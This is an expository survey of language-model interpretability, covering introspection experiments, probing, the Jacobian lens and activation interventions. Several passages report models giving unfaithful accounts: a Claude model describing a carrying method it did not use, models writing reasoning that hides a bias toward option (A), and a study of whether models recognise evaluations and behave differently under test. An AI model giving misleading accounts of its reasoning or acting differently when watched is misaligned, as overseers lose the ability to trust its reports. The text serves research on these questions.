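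Alex Grzankowski takes the opposite view in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024). Grzankowski calls it "wrongheaded" to judge GPT's intelligence from behaviour alone, as researchers at Microsoft had done, and recommends studying its internal mechanisms. Cappelen and Dever think that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for ascribing a mental state. Suppose a speaker produces sentences with a collection of shortcuts, which a separate grammar module in the brain occasionally corrects. In their view, the speaker is following the rules of grammar, even though a recording of the brain activity behind a particular sentence would show only shortcuts. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* supports part of their view, arguing that mechanistic tools cannot identify beliefs, desires and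 intentions without behavioural evidence.

Cappelen and Dever offer behaviour as *evidence* of a mind and don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. This is their reply to the objection from Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that answers questions as well as ChatGPT but knows nothing. They argue that the mere possibility of such a machine doesn't defeat the evidence. Similarly, if we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent shouldn't change our minds.

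This is a good reply to Block's original argument, which relies on nothing more than logical possibility. It is less successful against the hybrid machine, because memorised answers and shallow rules are explanations that researchers have actually confirmed in some cases. How strongly a piece of behaviour E supports competence depends on the ratio

P(E | competence) ÷ P(E | no competence).

If a competent model and one that had merely memorised the answers would each get 95% of some published problems right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a correct answer is no evidence for either. If the competent model would still get 95% right on new problems but the other would get 20%, each correct answer has a ratio of 4.75, and five independent ones together have a ratio of about 2,400. Behaviour can therefore be very strong evidence without anyone looking inside the model, but casual conversation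 is a poor way to collect it because nobody has controlled what the model saw in training.

The 99% success rate has a similar weakness. People achieved it by distinguishing other people and dogs from trees and refrigerators, none of which had been trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce what a person would write. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we merely recognise people and infer minds from that. They reply that we readily ascribe minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But the author of a story decides whether its creatures have minds, so fiction can't show how accurately we detect them.

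Cappelen and Dever's treatment of mistakes is more convincing. They describe a "performance-existence fallacy", which is inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. GPT-4, for instance, could name a celebrity's mother in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the mother's name in only 33%. They point out that people also recall facts better in one direction than in the other, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. So errors alone don't show that a model has no mind. They can still count against a specific claim, for example that a model tracks what the person with the transparent bag can see, because a model that did so should avoid certain errors.

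Blockhead is a problem for their account of what separates ELIZA from ChatGPT. They accept that Clever Hans could not add, because he responded to only a few cues. They contrast him with an imaginary mathematician who proves theorems by reading subtle reactions on his audience's faces, and who is flexible enough to count as doing mathematics. They suggest that a language model's simulation of thought is flexible in the same way, and so "the simulation has become the reality". But Blockhead is as flexible as anyone could want within its hour of conversation, so if flexibility made a simulation real, Blockhead would think. Their reply about Jones requires that flexibility be only evidence, in which case facts about how the system works could still outweigh it.

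Accepting the whole argument would also leave open whether the model represents anything in the sense defined at the start. Cappelen and Dever allow that part of thinking may happen outside the thinker, so for them a model could know that the keys are plural without any internal state that carries this information. Blockhead shows how a machine could make every verb agree with its subject without such a state. It would always continue "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the fence" with a plural verb, but it would find each verb in a separate recorded conversation, and no state of the machine would stand for a plural subject in both cases.

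## The model's own reports and written reasoning

If someone asks a chatbot why "are" is the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet", it will probably answer that the subject, "keys", is plural. This explanation is correct, but it is weak evidence that an internal state representing a plural subject led the model to choose the verb. Blockhead would give the same answer if its programmers had anticipated the question. Grammar books also give this explanation, so a model could have learned to repeat it while choosing its verbs in some other way.

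Models can describe thoughts and feelings fluently whether or not they have any, since human writing is full of such descriptions. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

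A self-report would be better evidence if it depended on the state it describes. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection:

- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality*: this influence runs through the model's activations. A model that rereads its own strange answers and concludes that something is wrong doesn't meet this criterion.
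- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. If stimulating some neurons makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may only have pushed it towards that word.

For example, a chatbot's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but may not be grounded, because post-training can teach a model to say this without inspecting its architecture.

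### Inserting a concept

To test grounding, an experimenter has to know what state the model is in and be able to change it. Lindsey did this by adding known concepts to the activations of Claude models:

1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for 100 other words. What remains is a vector for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
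3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding the vector at one layer.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it names the concept, or in the same phrase.

The last step addresses internality, because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Base models made this false claim fairly often, and injections didn't improve their overall score. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false positives across a range of prompts, and attribute the ability largely to post-training.

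These rates make a positive report much more informative than a denial. If the true false-positive rate were much above 3%, 100 trials without a false positive would be very unlikely. Even at 3%, the model would be about seven times as likely to report correctly after an injection as to give a false alarm without one. But it failed on about 80% of the trials with an injection, so its failure to report a state is very weak evidence that the state is absent.

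To test whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes more often. A vector might also steer the answer towards its word, and claiming to detect a thought is an easy way to say that word. When the question also invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

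It is harder to rule out that the model detects something unusual without having access to what it is. Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism and finds it unsurprising that the model then names the concept, since the injected vector pushes it towards that word anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. These models often detected an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that reports "I detect a thought about bread" may therefore have detected something but be partly guessing that it is about bread.

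Developers could train models to report their states better. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to report injected concepts and correctly named one, "volcano", that had not occurred in its training. The model can't have memorised that answer, but the result doesn't show that models introspect without such training.

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier states when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. He planted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in Claude's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread before the planted word, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect, so the answer depended on earlier activations as well as on the text. Claude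 had not chosen the word, however, so its claim to have meant it was false even though the claim was grounded in earlier activations.

### Information missing from the answers

A model can also carry information that its answers lack. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested whether models can predict which words a reader will emphasise. Software had assigned each word in a collection of audiobook recordings one of three levels of emphasis, and the models had to predict the level from the text alone. The simplest method gives each word the level it most often has in the training data:

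| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most frequent level for each word | 62.0% |
| Best commercial model, prompted | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted without examples | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, prompted with 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on Qwen's embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on Qwen's best layer | 66.7% |

The probe outperformed the prompts, but it learned from more than 100,000 labelled sentences, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis caution that the two methods use labelled data differently. Training the probe makes the measurement more precise without changing the model, whereas the model itself has to make use of examples in a prompt. They therefore base their claim about Qwen's representations on comparing the same probe at the embedding layer and at the best layer. The embedding layer encodes each word without its context, so the additional 3.8 points at the best layer come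 from context.

They think the gap most likely arises because the models answer a slightly different question. The labels record how one person read a sentence aloud, and two people's readings of the same text get the same label for only 63.8% of the words. GPT-4o gave the highest level to the last word of a sentence 81% of the time, compared with 32% in the recordings. It seems to be applying a rule of thumb about where emphasis belongs. However, asking Qwen which words would be longest and loudest didn't improve its answers.

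Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use "represent" to mean only that a linear classifier can recover the information. They don't claim that the model can use it, so their experiment provides evidence about the information condition but doesn't show whether the use condition is met.

### The words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model *can* put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the tokens the model produces then or later. For each layer they computed

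J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

where h(layer) is the activation vector at one token and h(final) is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 prompts to find what generally disposes the model to produce a word, regardless of the context. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token probabilities gives a ranked list of words. The part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reconstruct, which they call its J-space component, accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

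To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time across 50 similar questions.

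Other swaps changed what the model reported but not everything it did. After the model read a passage in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some other state must have guided the continuation, and the model's report would have misdescribed that state.

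In another test, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same length, and it broke its own lines in roughly the right place. It must have tracked the length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. The same kind of swap changed the answer to 65. So asking about a state can bring information into a form that the model wasn't using before. This is a stronger example of a gap between processing and report than the emphasis example, because the model used information that the lens didn't show.

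Gurnee and colleagues selected these directions for their effect on words, so some connection with the model's reports was inevitable. The spider experiment is more surprising because it showed a connection with silent reasoning, which the selection method did not guarantee. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name.

### Is this a global workspace?

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, most of the brain's specialised processes work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many of them, so that a person can talk about it, remember it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a language model. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model answered three different questions with China's capital, language and continent. Over a larger set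 of facts, though, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark but list differences from the brain. Recurrent loops sustain the contents of the human workspace, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the words in the J-space belong to the same idea.

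The theory also predicts "ignition", in which a faint or ambiguous stimulus enters the workspace either fully or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving the model a blend of the vectors for two countries. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of evidence, and they think it suggests that the system has limited capacity, though its limits may differ from those of the human system.

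The implications for consciousness depend on the theory one starts from. Gurnee and colleagues discuss *access* consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, and take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace, so under their theory a workspace in a language model would matter a great deal. Someone who thinks that experience requires a living body could accept all the measurements without concluding that the model is conscious.

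The model's own descriptions of experience don't settle this disagreement. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions, Claude described its stream of consciousness in more detached, mechanical language. But its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance, changed in the same way. These directions seem to support vivid writing about anyone's experience.

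### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contribute to the answer. For example, a transformer can keep track of the order of five books through a long series of swaps by writing the new order after each swap and reading it back. But the text is not necessarily a transcript of how the model reached its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

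But written steps can help a model even when they are invalid. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes after writing out a trace of a search algorithm's steps. The algorithm has exact rules, so they could check every step. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. Other models, trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, performed about as well and in some cases better. A correct path was therefore poor evidence that the trace was valid.

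A model's written reasoning can also be plausible yet leave out what determined the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including ones where (A) was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a step in its written reasoning by changing that step and letting the model continue. Suppose the model has written that the books now stand in the order B C A D E, and the last swap exchanges positions 1 and 5. The correct answer is E C A D B. If an experimenter changes the written order to B C D A E and the model answers E C D A B, it has used the altered order. If it still gives the correct answer, it must have recovered the order from elsewhere, perhaps from the original list of swaps.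 In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and cut it short, and found that models relied heavily on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

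## Probing: reading features off a model's activations

Probing is the most common way to find out what information a model's activations contain, whether or not that information appears in the model's output. Researchers have trained probes to detect parts of speech, the positions of pieces on a game board, and whether a statement is true.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The procedure has four steps:

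1. Collect sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and label each subject singular or plural.
2. Run the model on each one and record the activation vector at one layer and one token, for example the last.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from most of these vectors, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining vectors.

One of the simplest classifiers uses only averages. Let μ(plural) and μ(singular) be the average activation vectors for the two labels, and let

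θ = μ(plural) − μ(singular).

After the researcher subtracts the overall average from every activation, the probe classifies an activation x as plural if θ · x > 0. For example, if the plural and singular averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), then θ = (4, 2). A new activation of (1, −1) gives θ · x = 4 − 2 = 2, so the probe classifies it as plural.

This probe is linear because it uses a weighted sum of the activations. A small neural network could detect more complicated patterns as a probe, but many researchers prefer linear probes because the model's next layer also starts by computing weighted sums, so it could pick up the same feature in a single step.

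### A perfect score on an unused unit

Imagine a tiny network that chooses between "is" and "are". Its input x is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both copy the input, but only h₁ affects the output:

P("are") = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2h₁ + 0h₂.

| Subject | h₁ | h₂ | P("are") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | +1 | +1 | 88% |
| Singular | −1 | −1 | 12% |

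A probe that classifies positive values as plural is always right on either unit. Fixing h₂ at zero would not change which verbs the network chooses, but fixing h₁ at zero would make it give each verb a probability of 50%. Both units therefore meet the information condition, but only h₁ meets the use condition.

A probe trained on both units would not reveal the difference either. The average activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so θ = (2, 2), which gives the units equal weight although the network ignores one of them. Intervening on each unit would show which one the network uses.

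### Did the model compute the feature, or did the probe?

A probe can also succeed by learning the feature itself from the researcher's labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to match the word "walk" with the label "verb". Such a probe can succeed even if the activations only identify the word and don't represent its part of speech.

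Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. They call it a control task:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Walk" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel the whole dataset accordingly, so that "walk" is a preposition wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and test it on held-out text.

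The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researcher made them up. If the probe predicts them well, it must be good at memorising, and it may have memorised the real labels too. Hewitt and Liang therefore define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In one study, linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural network probes but more selective. Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were much more selective.

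Low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The activations may still contain the feature. In one experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), a probe was 97.5% accurate on the real task and 91.9% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of only 5.6 points. Voita and Titov also measured how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had the activations. The message is shorter if a simple rule gives the labels than if it has to include an arbitrary dictionary. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reports the results as 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the control task's random labels. The real labels were evidently much easier to recover from the activations,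 although the accuracies were close.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) point out a weakness of control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real task, so subtracting one score from the other compares two different kinds of problem.

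*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model to produce the labels itself. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, though another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. The random labels depend only on the word, which the activations usually identify.

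Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases at the main layers.

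Another shortcut is elimination. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for activations that carried information about a route the model had *not* chosen. In one experiment, a probe could work out the answer just from the route the model had chosen. In an experiment redesigned to block this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model failed to represent the other route, because a failed probe is evidence only about what that kind of probe can find.

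### Information that was there all along

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. Let T be the number of the subject, S the sentence and R the activations at some layer. The network computes R from S alone, so

I(T, R) ≤ I(T, S).

The data-processing inequality implies that processing an input can't add information about it, so a model's activations contain no information about a sentence's subject that isn't already in the sentence. The inequality also applies from one layer to the next, so a later layer can't contain more information about the subject than an earlier one. If a probe does better on the later layer, that is because the information is easier to extract there.

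For example, suppose an early layer records the number of each noun in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. A probe has to determine whether the two nouns have the *same* number:

| Phrase | Early layer | Same number? | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | Yes | +1 |
| The keys to the cabinets | (+1, +1) | Yes | +1 |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, +1) | No | −1 |
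| The keys to the cabinet | (+1, −1) | No | −1 |

In the early layer, the average activation is (0, 0) for both answers, so θ is zero and the probe based on averages can't distinguish them. The later layer multiplies the two numbers, and the same kind of probe is right every time there. If the four phrases are equally common, each layer carries one bit of information about the answer.

On this view, a probe measures how *accessible* information is to a certain kind of classifier. This corresponds to usable information, the second of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish. The view also implies that the information condition is very easy to meet. The words "The keys" already carry the subject's number, and a network with random weights may preserve it, so the comparison with random networks matters here too.

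### Can a probe detect grammatical sentences?

The probability a model assigns to a sentence is an unreliable guide to whether the sentence is grammatical, because people often write errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event may never have been written before. Two studies from 2026 examined whether a model's activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones more directly.

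Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They fitted probes based on averages, using each model's activations at the end of example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 datasets that each cover one grammatical contrast. A probe succeeded on a dataset if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points. The share of datasets on which a model's probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14m, the smallest model, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

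These figures are not accuracies. Even in five of the strongest models, successful probes classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Many kinds of grammatical error therefore leave a detectable trace along one direction in the activations, but that direction does not cleanly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Li and Kim's controls make the result more convincing:

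- *Timing.* In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes found no difference on the token before the error, but they often found one at the error itself.
- *Probability.* They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that merely detected probability should then have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model.
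- *Plausibility.* When the test sentences described things that made no sense, accuracy fell by 1.06 points on average.
- *Other contrasts.* Probes fitted to one grammatical dataset succeeded on 55.9% of the grammatical datasets, but grammar probes succeeded in only 11.2% of tests on features such as truth and plausibility.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, didn't use linguists' examples for training. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On BLiMP's sentences about subject-verb agreement, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B did better than the model's own probabilities:

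| Comparison | Model's probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the same sentence | 82% | 94% |
| Any grammatical sentence with any ungrammatical one | 61% | 84% |

The percentages are how often the grammatical sentence got the higher score. The gap is wider in the second row because a sentence's probability also depends on how unusual its words and meaning are, and those differ much more between unrelated sentences. The probabilities did better than the probe on pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

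Li and Kim found a less consistent advantage for probes. When they compared two versions of the same sentence, their probes did up to 13.4 points worse than the model's probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Li and Kim always used the last layer and a very simple probe, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the best layer, usually one near the middle. How far a probe outperforms the model's probabilities therefore depends partly on researchers' choices, such as which layer to probe.

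Li and Kim think their results settle whether language models can represent grammatical distinctions at all. They make a strong case in the weaker sense of "represent", which requires only that the information be accessible, but they don't show that the model uses this information to choose its words. Wang and colleagues found that probes worked to some extent on a tiny random selection of neurons, so the information is spread widely through the network. A researcher could therefore find it in many places that have no influence on the verb, as the network with two hidden units illustrates.

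A probe for grammatical sentences may also combine signals that the model never combines. One part of the activations might indicate an unexpected verb, and another a missing word. A probe that adds these signals together could accurately classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical even if no later stage of the model did so.

### The same concept in different words

To find a direction for a concept, researchers need examples with and without it, and must choose how to word them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied how much the wording matters by testing whether a model's activations distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. This distinction is important because a model that recognised a test might behave differently during it. Two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether the distinction is clearer in larger models.

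Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. For each pair, Noël took the difference between the average activations under the two wordings as a direction, and scored how well that direction separated a fixed set of test prompts. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so either earlier conclusion could have come from the choice of wording.

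Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each pair of wordings was largely the same on separate halves of the test prompts. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families.

The directions also varied with the wording. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions built from different tasks but the same pair of wordings had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of about 0.37, or an angle of 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would therefore have made each direction look very stable, even though it still depended on the pair of wordings used.

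Another problem was that a classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of test prompt apart almost perfectly, without using any activations. When Noël rebuilt published directions with randomly swapped labels, which removed the connection to evaluation, the rebuilt directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

Noël argues against treating a score from one wording as a measurement of the model. Models may still be able to tell when someone is testing them, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. A probe for grammatical number fitted only to phrases about keys and cabinets would carry the same risk. Li and Kim reduced this risk by using many datasets and checking whether a probe fitted to one worked on the others.

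### Places, dates and word associations

In a well-known 2024 paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to look for features of the world outside the text in Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of places and historical figures, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude or the year in which a person died. The probes explained 88–91% of the variation in coordinates and 79–84% of the variation in years of death. Gurnee and Tegmark described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

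In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked whether associations between words could explain these results. Older language software gives each word a single vector, the same in every sentence, based on the words that tend to occur near it. No network processes a city's name as a whole. If a probe can read a city's location from such vectors, reading it from a language model's activations is not evidence of more than word associations.

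Barenholtz used 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from the original study and trained the same kind of probe on several types of vector. The simplest method averaged the vectors of the words in a name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which assigns each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector and so distinguishes between places or people with the same name. The table compares the methods on names that have an article vector. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

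| Vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

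Word associations contain a perhaps surprising amount of geographic information. Barenholtz found, for instance, that the vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for the names of American universities. These associations help a probe estimate where a place is, even though neither kind of word is a description of its location.

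The language models still do better, particularly on distance. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of that of the article vectors, even though the right place is already identified for the article vectors. But most of the improvement over averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of places in the correct country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is better than Llama-2, although these guesses could not show whether one French town was north of another. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true latitudes, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe.

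Barenholtz also trained probes with whole continents left out. If a model encoded longitude along a single direction, a probe trained on the rest of the world should still work in the Americas. With each continent left out in turn, every probe did worse than guessing the average location. The language models did slightly better with dates. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the fixed vectors all scored below zero.

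The same objection applies to emotions. Other researchers had found directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories written under instructions never to name the emotion. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to identify the emotion in similar stories about 12 emotions and was right 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story can convey a man's desperation without the word "desperate" by mentioning that he has lost his job and faces arrest.

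The fixed vectors show that a probe could succeed even if a language model had no internal model of the world, so the probe's accuracy is not good evidence for or against one. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack an internal model. Word associations don't rule out representation, since a model might use the information they carry about a city's location to answer questions about distance.

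Barenholtz recommends tests in which the words alone suggest the wrong answer. For example, "The café moved from Paris to Dallas" and "The café moved from Dallas to Paris" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. A probe that correctly located the café after each sentence would have to rely on something the model had computed from word order.

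## Intervening: changing activations to see what the model uses

In the small network used earlier to illustrate probing, a probe can read the subject's number (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) from either hidden unit, but only h₁ affects the verb. Changing the units while the network is running reveals this difference. The table shows the effects of the kinds of intervention researchers use on language models, starting from a sentence with a singular subject.

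| Intervention | h₁ | h₂ | P("are") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 12% |
| Delete h₁ (set it to 0) | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Delete h₂ | −1 | 0 | 12% |
| Copy h₁ from a plural sentence | +1 | −1 | 88% |
| Copy h₂ from a plural sentence | −1 | +1 | 12% |
| Add 2 to both units | +1 | +1 | 88% |
| Add 10 to h₂ | −1 | +9 | 12% |

Deleting h₁ leaves the network with no basis for selecting a verb. Replacing h₁ with its value from a sentence with a plural subject makes the network produce a plural verb. The replacement is more informative than the deletion because many kinds of damage could reduce the network's accuracy to chance, but few would make it produce the right verb for a different subject.

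In a real language model, a feature is usually spread across many units, and each unit contributes to several features. Deleting a single unit can therefore have no effect or disturb several features at once, so researchers often intervene on a direction in the activations instead.

### Erasing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing a feature from a model's activations and measuring how much worse the model then performs. They start with a linear probe. If the probe's direction is θ, they replace each activation x with

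x′ = x − (θ · x / θ · θ) θ.

The probe in the earlier example has θ = (4, 2), and the activation is x = (1, −1). Since θ · x = 2 and θ · θ = 20, we subtract a tenth of θ from x and get x′ = (0.6, −1.2). Now θ · x′ = 0, and the probe can no longer classify the activation. A new probe might still find the feature along another direction, so the researchers train one on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

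Elazar and colleagues did this for six grammatical and semantic properties at the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts a word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object, etc.) | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |
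| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% | 94% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 94% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet erasing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed predictions (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the probe accuracies are hard to compare because some labels are easier to guess than others. But the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can detect accurately. Elazar and colleagues suggest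 that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies to one stage of processing, not the whole model.

The random control also shows that the most dramatic result in the table, from erasing grammatical relations, is one of the least informative. That erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. The evidence is better for the 12 parts of speech, where erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by about 4. When Elazar and colleagues then gave the model the correct part of speech for each word and retrained the final prediction step, accuracy fully recovered. When they did the same for grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%, which suggests that erasing them had probably removed other information too.

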